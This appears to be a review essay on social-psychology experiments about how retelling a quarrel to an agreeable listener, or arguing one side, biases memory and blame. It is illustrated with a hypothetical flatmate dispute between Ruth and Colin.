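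A week later, 109 of the students recalled the text again online, and the effect was gone. But in the 1978 experiment, a bias appeared even when participants first recalled the text after two weeks. The studies differ in too many ways to tell why. Perhaps a bias lasts longer when a person has told only one version of the story. Pinelli and colleagues suggest that it might also last if the speaker and listener stay in contact, as friends do.

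Judgement may work differently from memory here. Pinelli and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by McCann, Higgins and Fondacaro in which participants also described a person to two listeners with opposite opinions. A week later, participants' attitudes to the person leaned towards the second listener's opinion. If Ruth spoke to Colin's sister last, she might blame him less without remembering the quarrel any differently.

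### Rehearsal and source confusion

The experiments with feedback suggest that rehearsal alone does not cause the memory bias, but people might still confuse the original text with their own description. Researchers tested this possibility in experiments from 2008, which Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine review. Participants who slanted a description for money or on instruction showed no memory bias, and neither did those who wrote a caricature to entertain the listener.

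The researchers then showed participants short statements, such as "The person tries to save money", and asked whether each came from the original text or from their own description. If source confusion caused the bias, the participants who showed no bias should have been better at telling the two apart, but in three experiments they were not. They had not rehearsed the original more faithfully either. If anything, they reproduced fewer of its points correctly in both their descriptions and their recall.

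When the researchers pooled their results, epistemic trust was strongly associated with the memory bias. Rehearsal, accurate retrieval and the ability to tell the sources apart had much weaker associations, none of them significant.

These tests have two limits. They measured whether people remembered where particular statements came from, whereas the bias mainly affects tone. They also took place within the hour, and source memory may be much worse after a month.

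Cognitive dissonance is another possible explanation, but two of its predictions do not match the results. According to this theory, people who act against their beliefs feel discomfort and may reduce it by changing the beliefs. A student who has described Michael unfairly could avoid feeling dishonest by deciding that the description was accurate. A failed identification should then increase the discomfort and strengthen the bias, because the student has been unfair to no purpose. In both Cologne experiments with feedback, however, the bias disappeared after a failed identification. The theory also implies less bias among people who trust the listener, because they have less reason to feel dishonest, but the researchers found more bias among these people.

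Shared-reality theory explains these results better than its rivals do. Its weakness is that shared reality is measured mainly by ratings of trust, and people can trust someone's judgement without feeling connected to them. The misdirected messages are stronger evidence of a connection than the ratings are.

### Whose opinion counts

If trust matters, giving an out-group listener more authority should produce a memory bias. Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins found this in 2017 with German participants. They first confirmed that participants who had tailored their descriptions to an out-group listener showed less memory bias than those who had written for an in-group listener. The bias appeared with a Turkish listener when the person described was also Turkish, presumably because participants thought the listener would be a better judge of that person. It also appeared when three Turkish listeners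 agreed.

When several listeners agree with each other, a speaker can show a memory bias without writing anything. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine describe a 2007 experiment in which participants with one listener showed the bias only if they had written a description. Participants with three like-minded listeners showed it without writing, and they trusted the group more than the other participants trusted their single listener. This may explain why people who only expected an audience showed a bias in studies from the 1950s but not in the 1978 experiment. The audiences in the 1950s studies were groups with a common view, while the 1978 audience was a single stranger.

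Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine suggest that a close friend, parent or spouse might have as much authority as a group. If so, knowing that Tom dislikes Colin could bias Ruth's memory before she tells him anything.

The student temp in the earlier experiment affected memory while the more experienced board member did not, so a listener's expertise alone is not enough to have this effect. *The Role of Audience Status in Sharing Reality* attributes the difference to trust, which here included both confidence in the listener's judgement and willingness to be close to the listener.

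Wanting to get along with the listener also seems to matter. In *You Are the One I Want to Communicate With!*, participants described an ambiguous person to a listener they saw as either desirable or undesirable to communicate with. Only those with a desirable listener adjusted their descriptions to fit the listener's opinion, and only they showed a memory bias. Because the others had not slanted their descriptions, the experiment cannot show whether liking the listener also affects memory once someone has given a slanted account.

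A Japanese experiment, run outside the research group that developed the theory, found a role for trust. Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, had 57 students describe a laptop to six others who had praised or criticised it. The students adjusted their descriptions to fit that opinion when they trusted the six and saw them as a real group. Their descriptions then influenced their own impressions of the laptop. The study measured judgement and collected the trust ratings after the descriptions, so it provides little evidence about whether trust changes memory.

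*Creating shared reality in interpersonal and intergroup communication* (Echterhoff and Higgins, 2017) combines these findings in a single framework. A speaker can draw on her own judgement, the listener's judgement and what she said to the listener, and each has more influence the more confident she is that it is valid. In Cologne, the students' own judgement probably had little influence, because they had just read an ambiguous text about a stranger. Ruth is much more likely to be confident in her own judgement.

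### Building a view and checking one

Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that Armin helped the Cologne students construct a view of Michael rather than verify one they already held. In 1979, Russell Fazio compared constructing and verifying a view to stages of research, in which a scientist first explores a question and later tests a hypothesis. Success feedback did verify that the Cologne students' descriptions had worked, but the views behind those descriptions had come partly from Armin.

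Someone who complains about a quarrel usually has a view of it already. If Ruth blames Colin before she speaks to Tom, then her own judgement, Tom's opinion and her account to him all agree. Under the framework, she has good reason to be confident in that view. But if her memory later favours her own side, it might have done so even if she had never spoken to Tom.

To find out what the listener's agreement adds, researchers would need to compare people who start with equally firm views. Some would talk to a listener who agrees with them, some to a listener whose opinion they do not know, and some to nobody. Experiments that vary only whether the listener likes or dislikes a stranger cannot answer this question.

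Which listener matters most may also depend on whether Ruth is forming a view or checking one. Echterhoff and colleagues cite evidence from Fazio that people who are still forming a view prefer to compare it with the views of similar people, whereas people who are checking one often prefer someone dissimilar. Tom, as Ruth's friend, may help her form an opinion. Agreement from Colin's sister might do more to convince Ruth that an opinion she already holds is correct, since the sister has no obvious reason to take Ruth's side.

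People also react differently to disagreement once they have put effort into a view. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that such people may avoid the conversation or prepare to defend themselves. The Cologne students had no stake in Michael, and one report of failure was enough to remove the slant from their recall. If Tom told Ruth that her story didn't sound like Colin, she might remember the drawer, but she might also decide that Tom doesn't know Colin very well.

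## Complaining about a roommate in a letter

Students in the audience-tuning experiments wrote for a listener whose opinion they knew. Their memories may have been biased partly by the listener and partly by telling a slanted story. Tversky and Marsh (2000), in *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories*, tested how much telling a slanted story biases memory when nobody replies. They used letters instead of conversation because a listener's attentiveness can itself change what a speaker says and remembers.

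### The roommate experiment

In the first experiment, 75 Stanford undergraduates spent five minutes studying a story about "your" first week in a flat with two new roommates. Women read about Lisa and Rachel, and men read the same story about David and Mike. Each roommate did nine sociable, nine annoying and nine neutral things. Lisa, for example, spills red wine on your new white carpet while mixing drinks for her friends. Rachel leaves dirty dishes in the sink but is a great dancer.

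After a two-minute break, the students had up to ten minutes to write about one roommate, whom the experimenter chose. A third complained to the university housing office, which would move them only if the roommate was inconsiderate. Another third recommended the roommate to a fraternity or sorority (a student social club) that cared only about sociability and sport. The rest wrote everything they could remember about the roommate, with no purpose in mind. Twenty minutes later, all of them rated both roommates' characters and then wrote as much of the original story as they could remember.

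The slanted letters contained about as many useful facts as the neutral accounts, but they left out facts that didn't suit their purpose and added judgements, such as that David was a slob. They averaged 4.2 such additions, compared with 0.4 in the neutral accounts.

Students who had written a slanted letter later recalled more of the facts that suited it. They remembered an average of 4.46 of these nine facts about the roommate in the letter, compared with 3.87 about the other roommate. For facts that would have suited the opposite letter, the averages were almost equal, at 4.03 and 3.95. This pattern narrowly missed statistical significance (F(1, 42) = 3.72, p < 0.06). It came mainly from the complaints. When Tversky and Marsh analysed the two kinds of letter separately, the bias was significant for complaints (p < 0.03) but not for recommendations.

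Tversky and Marsh suggest several reasons why complaining had more effect. The annoying acts resembled one another more than the sociable ones did, were negative, and harmed "you" directly. These reasons would also apply to Ruth's complaints about Colin.

Students who had complained about Lisa in their letters did not rate her as detectably messier or more inconsiderate than other students did. Similarly, Todorov found that people who were told to slant a description had biased memories but unbiased impressions. The students knew that their letters were one-sided, and may have corrected for this in their opinion of Lisa but not in their memory.

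### Blaming the wrong roommate

Some students remembered a real event but attributed it to the wrong person. In *Narratives of Space, Time, and Life*, Tversky (2004) gives the example of students who had complained about Mike and later recalled that he spilled the wine, although David did it. Ruth would make the same error if she remembered Colin still owing her half of the internet bill when she owed him.

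Tversky and Marsh attribute such errors to a schema, a general idea that organises details and helps fill gaps. Someone who has formed a schema of Mike as the inconsiderate roommate may remember that somebody spilled wine and assume it was Mike. In the first experiment, these errors tended to fit the letter, but they were few and the trend was not quite significant (p < 0.07).

The second experiment used a recognition test to look for more of these errors. The researchers recruited 166 students and discarded the data of 27, most of whom had written unsuitable letters in large group sessions. After writing, the students answered 128 questions such as "Did Lisa play volleyball?", which asked about each activity once for each roommate. The table shows how many times, on average, students said yes.

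| | Roommate in the letter | Other roommate |
|---|---|---|
| After a complaint: annoying acts, correct | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| After a complaint: sociable acts, correct | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| After either slanted letter: acts that suited it, wrong | 3.14 | 2.56 |
| After either slanted letter: acts that did not suit it, wrong | 2.96 | 3.00 |

Students who had complained about Lisa were better at recognising her annoying acts. But students who had written slanted letters also wrongly attributed to the roommate they wrote about more acts that fit the letter's slant (p < 0.06). So they may have become more willing to say they recognised such acts, rather than better at remembering them.

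The comparison with neutral writers also weakens this result. They too recognised more facts about the roommate they had described, and neither kind of slanted letter produced a pattern significantly different from theirs.

### Selective rehearsal and schemas

A one-sided telling could also bias memory through selective rehearsal. People remember a fact better after retrieving it, so if Ruth tells Tom about the heater and the text messages, she will probably recall those facts more easily next week. But rehearsal alone cannot easily explain why somebody remembers the wrong roommate spilling the wine, unless the letter already contained that mistake. Tversky and Marsh found few such mistakes in the letters.

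The third experiment compared slanted and neutral accounts that repeated similar amounts of incriminating evidence. Sixty-two students read a story in which Ellington Breese, a factory owner, was murdered with poison gas. The suspects were his nephew, who had gambling debts, and his secretary, who was rumoured to have embezzled money. The story contained seven incriminating and three exonerating facts about each suspect. Thirty-seven students wrote a prosecutor's closing speech against a suspect chosen by the experimenter, and the other 25 wrote down what they remembered about one suspect.

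The two kinds of account included similar proportions of the incriminating facts (61% and 66%). Even so, the prosecutors later recalled more incriminating facts about the suspect they had accused than about the other suspect, while the neutral writers did not, a significant difference between the groups (F(1, 54) = 5.58, p < 0.03). Prosecutors also made more errors that counted against the accused, such as turning a harmless fact into a suspicious one. The evidence that they did this more than neutral writers was weaker (p < 0.10), and the difference appeared only for the secretary.

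Assigning the suspects was important because participants who choose for themselves may pick the suspect whose incriminating acts they already remember best. This could explain the result of a 1981 experiment by Greene, in which participants read a similar story, decided who was guilty and later remembered evidence that fitted their verdict. Ruth also chose her own side, so what she already remembered best may have influenced her choice.

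In the fourth experiment, 16 students complained about a roommate in general terms, and 13 of them mentioned no event from the story. They also listed five adjectives describing the roommate and rated how well each applied. The students later recalled an average of 3.8 annoying acts by that roommate and 2.2 by the other, but similar numbers of sociable acts (2.4 and 2.1). This result was marginal in the main analysis (p < 0.07), and a recognition test showed no bias.

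If the effect is real, Ruth might bias her memory merely by telling Tom that Colin is impossible to live with. But it is hard to call Lisa inconsiderate without thinking of something she did, so the students may have silently rehearsed her annoying acts. Tversky and Marsh acknowledge they could not rule this out.

Marsh (2007), in *Retelling is not the same as recalling*, concludes that both rehearsal and schemas contribute. A later experiment by Marsh's doctoral student Eslick points more towards rehearsal. In *The Memorial Consequences of Retellings and Their Underlying Cognitive Mechanisms* (2011), Eslick had people read about two houses and two restaurants and then promote one of each. Half wrote an elaborate account that included their opinions, and half just listed the good points. The analysis included 100 participants.

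Twenty minutes later, participants correctly recalled 56% of the key features of the places they had written about and 45% of the features of the others. The advantage did not depend on whether they had written an account or a list. Both groups also wrongly attributed more features to places they had promoted than to the others (6% against 3%). Neither effect therefore seems to require telling an elaborate story.

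This does not rule out schemas, because the people who wrote lists were also trying to sell a house and could have formed a favourable idea of it. Their lists already contained some features of the wrong house, which they may simply have repeated later. But Eslick identifies a real weakness in the earlier comparisons. Tversky and Marsh's neutral writers rehearsed a different selection of facts from the slanted writers, so the groups differed in more than point of view.

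Tversky and Marsh found no sign that leaving facts out made people forget them. Students who complained about Lisa remembered her sociable acts about as well as Rachel's, although in other research, practising some items in a category has made the unpractised ones harder to recall. So if Ruth talks about the heater and leaves out the drawer, she might remember the heater better and the drawer no worse.

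Tversky describes the four experiments as independent replications, which overstates their consistency. Several of the main results fell just short of significance, and the recognition results were weak. The evidence is better for a small bias in recall, especially after a complaint or accusation.

### Why instructed writers showed a bias here

These results agree with Todorov's but seem to conflict with those of Kopietz and colleagues, whose students showed no reliable memory bias after slanting a description on instruction. Everyone who wrote a slanted letter in Tversky and Marsh's study was also following instructions.

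One likely reason is that the researchers measured different things. Kopietz and colleagues rated the tone of what students recalled, while Tversky and Marsh counted which acts students recalled and whom they attributed each act to. A student can remember one more of Lisa's annoying acts without describing her more harshly. Trust in a listener may mainly affect tone, while telling a one-sided story may be enough to change which facts people recall. No experiment described so far has tested both outcomes in the same people.

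In Cologne, the bias disappeared when participants learned that their messages had failed. Tversky and Marsh's students, by contrast, heard nothing about their letters and had no reason to doubt them.

### Talking about a violent film

A friend might ask Ruth how she felt, while a landlord would probably ask what happened. In *How Eyewitnesses Talk about Events*, Marsh, Tversky and Hutson (2005) tested whether this difference affects memory. They showed 75 people a seven-minute film clip in which gangsters murder a family. Speaking to a video camera, a third of the participants then described the events and another third described their emotional reactions. The rest did not talk about the film. Twenty-five minutes later, everyone took several memory tests, including a written account of what had happened in the clip.

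| | Described events | Described feelings | Did not talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key events recalled | 64% | 65% | 57% |
| Average number of errors | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Share of errors that were major | 23% | 45% | 33% |

Talking in either way helped people recall more events. People who had described their feelings made about as many errors as the others, but a larger share of their errors were major, such as naming the wrong person as a victim. This difference was significant when they were compared with people who had described the events (p < 0.01), but not with people who had not talked (p = 0.11). It is therefore unclear whether talking about feelings made memory worse or talking about events made it better.

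The difference also disappeared when Marsh and colleagues asked specific questions, such as where the little boy was hiding, or had participants pick out the culprits from photographs. The researchers suggest that the way people have told a story matters most when they must recall it without the cues a specific question gives. Ruth might give a one-sided account if asked "What happened?" but still remember the drawer if asked "Where was the bill before you showed it to Colin?"

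People who had talked about their feelings were better at remembering how they felt after the film. They also put more opinions into their accounts, although they had been told to give only facts. None of them had taken sides in a dispute, so the experiment does not show that sympathy for a speaker's feelings makes her remember a conflict in her own favour.

### How often people alter their own stories

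Experimenters told the letter writers to be one-sided, but people often slant stories without being told to. In *Spinning the stories of our lives* (Marsh and Tversky, 2004), participants kept a record of stories they told about events in their own lives. They reported altering 61% of the stories but considered only 42% inaccurate, so they apparently thought that some changes still left a story essentially true.

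Tversky found that the tellers, who were undergraduates, left out important details in 36% of their stories, exaggerated in 26%, played something down in 25% and added something in 13%. Some stories were altered in more than one of these ways. The tellers mostly exaggerated to entertain and left things out to inform. According to In-Mind's *Was that how it happened?*, a review of research on memory and conversation, participants changed their accounts of 76% of the events they described more than once. They attributed the changes to having different audiences.

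These figures include only changes that people noticed and were willing to report, so the true rates may be higher. They also describe what people said, not what they later remembered. Still, the most common change was leaving something out, which is also the main way the slanted letters differed from the neutral accounts.

Listeners can rarely correct for this. In another study that Tversky describes, students who kept records of stories they heard suspected alterations about as often as tellers admitted them. But the listeners reported far more exaggeration than the tellers did, so they probably weren't detecting the actual changes. Tversky notes that when someone tells one side of a dispute, a listener may have no way to detect a plausible omission. If Ruth doesn't mention the drawer, Tom will agree with a version of the quarrel that leaves it out.

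### Separating the listener from the telling

An agreeable listener may affect memory only by encouraging people to tell a more one-sided story. If Tom nods whenever Ruth criticises Colin, she may list more of Colin's faults and leave out her own. Telling the story this way could then bias her memory, as writing the letters did.

Comparing people who talked to an agreeable friend with people who talked to nobody cannot separate the effect of telling a one-sided story from the effect of the friend's agreement. To isolate the effect of agreement, a researcher could ask all participants to write equally one-sided accounts, then send an agreeing reply to a random half and no reply to the rest. If both groups later showed the same bias, the telling would be enough to explain it. Adding a third group who wrote neutral accounts would show how much bias the one-sided telling had caused.

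This design would miss any encouragement that a listener gives while someone is talking. To measure that, researchers could compare live conversations with agreeable and neutral listeners, and record which facts each speaker mentions and what she remembers later. They would need the neutral listener because having any audience may change a story. In *Remembering and Communicating Climate Change Narratives*, people who simply recalled a story stayed closest to the original. Those who told it to an audience changed it more, by about the same amount whatever the audience's world view.

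The researchers would also need to study real quarrels and test memory after longer delays. The roommates and murder suspects were fictional, the students had no stake in them, and the main memory tests came less than half an hour after the writing. Marsh and colleagues expect larger effects outside the laboratory because people tell important stories many times, but their participants told theirs only once. *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events* examines how telling a deliberately one-sided story affects blame in both invented and real relationship conflicts.

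## Arguing one side of a couple's quarrel

Tversky and Marsh tested their letter writers less than half an hour after they wrote. In *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events Over Time*, McGregor and Holmes (1999) tested people up to 40 weeks after they had told a one-sided story. Blame shifted immediately, but a bias in memory appeared only at six weeks. Nobody replied to these stories either, so the results show the effect of telling a story, not the effect of a listener.

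### Kim, Jim and their lawyers

In the first experiment, 58 students at the University of Waterloo read a 45-line account of a quarrel between a couple, Kim and Jim. The evidence against each was about equal, and much of it was ambiguous. Kim had once secretly visited an old boyfriend at night, but the text did not say what they did. Jim had driven a woman named Natasha home after an exam and gone inside, where he said she kissed him. When he told Kim, she was furious.

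The students spent 20 minutes reading the account and listing every detail that could make either partner look bad. On average they found 9.3 details against Kim and 8.2 against Jim. The experimenters then made each student the lawyer of one partner, chosen at random, and gave them another 20 minutes to write a story in which their client was blameless. All the students knew that the stories were slanted and that others were arguing the opposite case. Eleven complained about having to defend the wrong person.

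McGregor and Holmes had the students study both sides first because people who tell others about a quarrel usually know the facts thoroughly, whereas participants in the 1978 saying-is-believing experiment had only briefly seen the facts they were given.

Two weeks later, the students answered three questions about blame by marking a 15-centimetre line, where 0 meant that everything was Jim's fault and 15 that everything was Kim's. Jim's lawyers averaged 8.7 and Kim's lawyers 7.6 (F(1, 55) = 4.93, p < 0.05). The difference was small, but students still leaned towards the side the experimenters had picked for them.

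Forty of the students then took two memory tests. First they wrote down every detail they remembered against Kim and against Jim. Then they judged whether ten statements about the quarrel were true. All ten were false, five of them damaging to Kim and five to Jim. One false statement was that Kim had eavesdropped on Jim's call. In the original, she only thought about lifting the telephone receiver to check whether he was talking to Natasha.

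Neither the recall test nor the recognition test showed a bias towards the side the student had argued (standardised coefficients of −0.07 and 0.06). Students who recalled relatively more details against Kim did blame her more (0.44), so the recall test measured something related to blame.

The other 18 students spent five minutes rereading their own lists of details before they rated blame. The gap between the two groups of lawyers was 1.2 centimetres among these students and 1.1 among those who had not reread their lists. If blame had shifted because the students had forgotten the other side's evidence, rereading should have narrowed the gap.

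The experiment shows that blame can shift when researchers detect no bias in memory, but these groups were too small to show that memory was unbiased. With 40 students, the recall result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.25 between the side they argued and what they remembered.

### Six weeks and forty weeks later

The second experiment followed 99 students for longer and used ten questions about blame, with answers from −4 (Jim's fault) to 4 (Kim's fault). About half the students rated blame right after writing their stories, and all the students rated it six weeks later. At 40 weeks, McGregor and Holmes emailed the 71 students who had email addresses, and 39 replied. The last row of the table comes from a third experiment, in which students reread the whole account before rating blame.

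| | Jim's lawyers | Kim's lawyers | Difference | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after writing | 0.67 | −0.74 | 1.41 | 51 |
| 6 weeks later | 0.51 | −0.20 | 0.71 | 99 |
| 40 weeks later | 0.90 | −0.13 | 1.03 | 39 |
| 2 weeks later, after rereading | 0.63 | −0.76 | 1.39 | 57 |

All four differences were statistically significant. In the second experiment, the gap hardly changed among the 22 students who rated blame all three times (1.11, then 1.17, then 1.15). At six weeks, students who had not rated blame on the first day gave similar ratings to those who had, so the effect did not depend on remembering an earlier answer.

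The 40-week result is striking for a 20-minute exercise, but with 39 replies, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2 points. The students who replied may also have been unusual. McGregor and Holmes found that they resembled the full group in age, sex, memory and how they rated their stories, but did not report comparing them on blame. The 22 who answered every time had a gap of 1.17 at six weeks, compared with 0.71 for everyone. That may be chance, or students who had come to believe their stories may have been more willing to answer an email about Kim and Jim.

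At six weeks, the students' memory was also biased. They recalled relatively more details against the person they had accused and accepted relatively more false statements about that person. Overall, they remembered about a fifth less than the students in the first experiment had after two weeks. At 40 weeks, they recalled only about one and a half details against each partner, and recall no longer helped to explain whom they blamed. The email did not include the recognition test.

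McGregor and Holmes had expected a memory bias to be strongest after an intermediate delay. Soon after writing, people can still remember the evidence on both sides. Later they forget the facts they left out faster than the facts they used, and they start to mistake their own embellishments for details of the original. Eventually they forget almost everything, including the facts that suited their story. People may remember the details of a real quarrel longer than those of Kim and Jim's, so the bias could also last longer.

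The evidence for this timetable is weaker than the evidence that memory was biased at six weeks. The two-week result comes from an experiment with 40 students and the six-week result from another with 99, so the first could have missed a bias of the same size. The recall tests also differed. Students in the first experiment had one sheet for details against Kim and another for details against Jim, which may have prompted them to search equally hard for both, while students in the second had a single sheet. No student took a memory test on the first day. To establish when the bias begins, researchers would need to give the same test to randomly chosen groups at each delay.

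Even so, the six-week result is partial evidence against the view that memory biases come from weak learning. The students spent 20 minutes collecting evidence for both sides before arguing for one, and their memories still came to favour the side they had argued.

### Remembering the verdict without the evidence

McGregor and Holmes propose that a one-sided story affects blame in two ways. The first is through memory for evidence. When a student is asked who was at fault and thinks back over the quarrel, more of the details that come to mind count against Kim. The second, which they call the storytelling heuristic, is through the gist of the story. The student remembers concluding that Kim neglected Jim and then overreacted, and answers from that conclusion without reviewing the details.

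Ruth could likewise go on blaming Colin because she remembers having concluded that he was taking advantage of her, whatever else she remembers.

The psychologists Roger Schank and Robert Abelson argued in 1995 that people keep a simple "skeleton" of each story they tell and then remember only what fits it. As they put it, "We lose the original and keep the copy." McGregor and Holmes agree about the skeleton but think it can affect judgement even while memory for the original is still good. They cite a similar result from Pennington and Hastie, whose mock jurors gave more extreme ratings of guilt when each witness told a complete story than when witnesses testified issue by issue, although the jurors' memory for the evidence was no more biased.

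McGregor and Holmes looked for gists directly by asking the students, at the end of the 40-week email, whether they remembered anything particularly well. Twenty-seven replied with short summaries. One wrote that Kim had confronted Jim when she was already angry and had given him no chance to explain. Without knowing which side each student had argued, a rater judged that 12 summaries blamed Kim, seven blamed Jim and eight were neutral.

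The summaries correlated with the students' blame ratings at the time (0.55) and with their ratings at six weeks (0.61). McGregor and Holmes take the second correlation as a sign that the gists already existed at six weeks, when the students could still remember some of the evidence. But students who had simply kept the same opinion for 34 weeks would produce the same correlation. The students had also rated blame just before writing the summaries, so some may have been restating their judgement.

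### Why a convincing story changed blame but not memory

After writing, the students in the second experiment rated from 1 to 7 how easy it had been to make their case and how convincing it was. These ratings strongly predicted whether they later believed their own case. At six weeks, after controlling for biased recall, McGregor and Holmes found that the 62 students who gave higher ratings blamed the person they had accused (a coefficient of 0.31), while the 36 who gave lower ratings blamed their own client (−0.39).

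The proposed explanation is that people treat how easily they can build a case as evidence of whether it is true. A student who struggles to make Jim look innocent may conclude that Jim isn't, and then remember the gist of the quarrel as the opposite of the story he wrote.

Students with weak stories, however, showed about as much memory bias as students with strong ones. A student who had failed to convince himself that Jim was innocent still recalled relatively more of the evidence against Kim. For such students, the gist and the biased memory shifted blame in opposite directions and roughly cancelled out.

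If the gist had guided students' recall, as a schema is supposed to, those with weak stories should have remembered more evidence against their own client. They did not, so McGregor and Holmes conclude that the bias probably arose during the writing. The students had chosen, interpreted, elaborated on and repeated certain facts, which made those facts easier to remember whatever the students ended up believing. Schemas may still have had some influence, but less than the writing itself. Eslick's later results also pointed more towards rehearsal.

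The students' earlier opinions could explain the effect on blame more simply. A student who already thought Kim was at fault would find it easy to defend Jim, and would probably still blame Kim six weeks later. A student who thought Jim was at fault would find this hard and would go on blaming Jim. Convincing stories would then appear to change people's minds, and weak ones to backfire, even if their quality had no effect.

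McGregor and Holmes tried to control for this using the number of details each student had first listed against Kim and Jim. That is a rough measure of opinion, because one detail may matter more to a reader than five others. They did not ask the students whom they blamed before assigning the sides. A stronger test would make the task easier or harder at random, for example by asking some students for two arguments and others for twelve. The objection applies only to the role of story quality. The students' earlier opinions do not explain why Jim's lawyers as a group blamed Kim more than Kim's lawyers did, because the experimenters assigned the clients.

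If feeling that one has made a good case affects judgement, an agreeable listener could strengthen that feeling. Ruth may be unsure of her story until Tom says it makes perfect sense. On this account, his reply would make her blame Colin more, but the facts she remembered later would depend on what she had told him.

The Cologne experiments suggest otherwise, since students' recall lost its slant after they learned that the listener had failed to identify the person. The experiments differ in several ways that might explain this. The Cologne researchers rated the tone of recall within the hour, while McGregor and Holmes counted details after six weeks. The listener's failure raised the doubts in Cologne, while the Waterloo students found their own stories weak. None of the experiments described so far has varied a listener's reply and then tested memory for particular facts weeks later.

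### Rereading the whole quarrel

In the third experiment, 57 students at Carleton University wrote their stories as Jim's or Kim's lawyer and came back two weeks later. This time the experimenters had them reread the complete account of the quarrel and then asked for their own opinion. Jim's lawyers still blamed Kim more than Kim's lawyers did, by 1.39 points (p < 0.0001), a gap about as large as the one immediately after writing in the second experiment.

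The students had just read all the facts, so forgetting cannot explain this. If Colin showed Ruth her own reminders and the date on the bill, he might correct her memory without making her blame him any less.

But rereading would not necessarily remove a slanted interpretation. A student who had spent 20 minutes arguing that Kim cheated on Jim could read again that she "visited" her old boyfriend and still take it to mean an affair. The experiment makes it unlikely that missing evidence caused the shift in blame, but the students may have read the evidence in a biased way rather than just relying on a remembered conclusion.

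The students had also completed a questionnaire on their need for structure, with questions such as whether they disliked uncertain situations. The effect was strongest among high scorers and almost absent among low scorers. McGregor and Holmes suggest that people who dislike ambiguity would rather rely on a conclusion they already have than reexamine mixed evidence.

The difference between high and low scorers came mainly from Kim's lawyers, perhaps because a man who lies and cheats is a more familiar character than a woman who neglects her partner for her career. If stock characters make a story easier to believe, Ruth can use one too, the flatmate who sponges off everyone.

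### Whether biased memory caused the blame

Because the experimenters assigned the sides at random, the differences between the two groups of lawyers are good evidence that arguing a side changed both blame and memory. The evidence that the change in memory caused any of the change in blame is much weaker. McGregor and Holmes tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. The paths through recall and recognition at six weeks were only just significant (z = 2.0 and 2.1, where 1.96 is the usual threshold).

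The order of the questions adds to the doubt, because the students rated blame before they took the memory tests. Those who had just blamed Kim may have searched their memories for reasons. Dawtry, in *Rape myth acceptance, victim blame and memory reconstruction*, had the same problem in research on people who accept myths about rape. Their distorted memories could have led them to blame the victim more, but the reverse could equally well be true. Both explanations also fitted the combined data from two studies.

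The supposedly direct effect of gist has a related weakness. The researchers calculated this effect by subtracting the part that their memory tests account for from the total effect on blame. But counting details would miss a change in how a student remembered the story if the student recalled every event but had come to think of Jim's confession as cold or calculating. Some of the apparent direct effect could therefore be a change in memory that the tests did not measure.

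The first three experiments also lacked a group that read about the quarrel but wrote nothing. The results show that Kim's and Jim's lawyers diverged, but not how much writing changed either group.

McGregor and Holmes have good replies to some other objections. The students had little reason to think the experimenters wanted a particular answer, since other students were arguing the opposite case. Cognitive dissonance is also an unlikely cause. If students had changed their minds to justify the effort of writing an unfair story, those who found the writing hard should have changed most, but those who found it easy did.

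### The students' own conflicts

In the fourth experiment, 56 students at Waterloo each described a real incident from the past few months in which a friend or partner had hurt, upset or angered them. They chose two words for their feelings and rated how strongly they felt each one from 0 to 10, with an average of 5.6. The experimenters then assigned each student to write about the incident for 20 minutes as their own lawyer, as the other person's lawyer or as an unbiased reporter.

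Six of the 19 students asked to defend the other person refused. With so many missing, McGregor and Holmes could no longer treat that group as a random sample, so they left it out of the analysis. The experiment therefore cannot show whether arguing the other side makes people less angry. The refusals do suggest a practical limit, since about a third of these students would not write something unfair in favour of a person who had hurt them, even though students were willing to write something unfair about Kim or Jim.

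Eight weeks later, the experimenters telephoned the students, read them their original summaries and asked how strongly they now felt the same two emotions. The 18 who had argued their own case averaged 4.7, compared with 3.1 for the 17 who had written as reporters (F(1, 31) = 4.48, p < 0.05). Both groups were less upset than the students had been at the start. All the students had written something, so the difference might have arisen because arguing one's own side kept the anger going or because impartial reporting helped it fade.

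This experiment is the closest of the four to Ruth's situation because these students had a stake in the events. But it measured only how upset they were, not who they thought was to blame. It also couldn't test recall, because the experimenters read the summaries aloud.

Research on forgiveness shows why a change in feeling is poor evidence of a change in memory. *The emotional impact of forgiveness on autobiographical memories of past wrongdoings* (Fernández-Miranda, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people remember a forgiven wrong differently or mainly feel differently about it. According to PsyPost's *Scientists shed light on how forgiveness does and doesn't reshape memories*, people felt less strongly about forgiven wrongs, but the details and clarity of their memories were unchanged. The pattern was similar for wrongs people had done and been forgiven for. *Memories of forgiven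 wrongs* (Fernández-Miranda, Faul and colleagues, 2026) also describes recent evidence as favouring a change in emotion without a change in detail. The students who wrote as reporters could likewise have calmed down while remembering exactly what the other group did.

The result also may not apply to people who were in the wrong. In two studies, Buzzo, Cardenas Egusquiza and Berntsen (2026, *Guilt Endures While Anger Fades*) found that people's distress about being wronged had faded by the time they recalled it, while distress about wronging someone else had grown. Ruth's anger about the bill might fade on its own while her discomfort about the insult grew, which would give her a reason to tell that part of the story differently.

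A better test would use a recorded conflict. For *Attachment Working Models Twist Memories of Relationship Events*, researchers filmed couples having two conflict discussions and tested each partner's memory of them a week later. Among people who had been relatively distressed, those who tend to avoid closeness remembered being less supportive than they had first reported. Researchers could ask such couples to write about the discussion as lawyers or reporters, then compare what each person remembered with the video.

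### How victims and wrongdoers tell the story

The experimenters assigned Kim's and Jim's lawyers their sides, but in a real quarrel people take a side because of what they did or suffered. In *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990) asked people to write about a time somebody had angered them and a time they had angered somebody else. As victims, they tended to describe the other person's behaviour as arbitrary or incomprehensible, and the harm as lasting. As perpetrators, they gave understandable reasons for their actions and treated the incident as over. Because the same people wrote both kinds of account, the differences cannot simply reflect two kinds of personality.

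The accounts also suggested that some quarrels begin when a victim puts up with several provocations in silence, then responds to all of them at once. The perpetrator, who has noticed only the latest one, sees an overreaction. Ruth's insult, for example, came after a month of the heater and two reminders, but Colin may have seen it as a response to one late bill.

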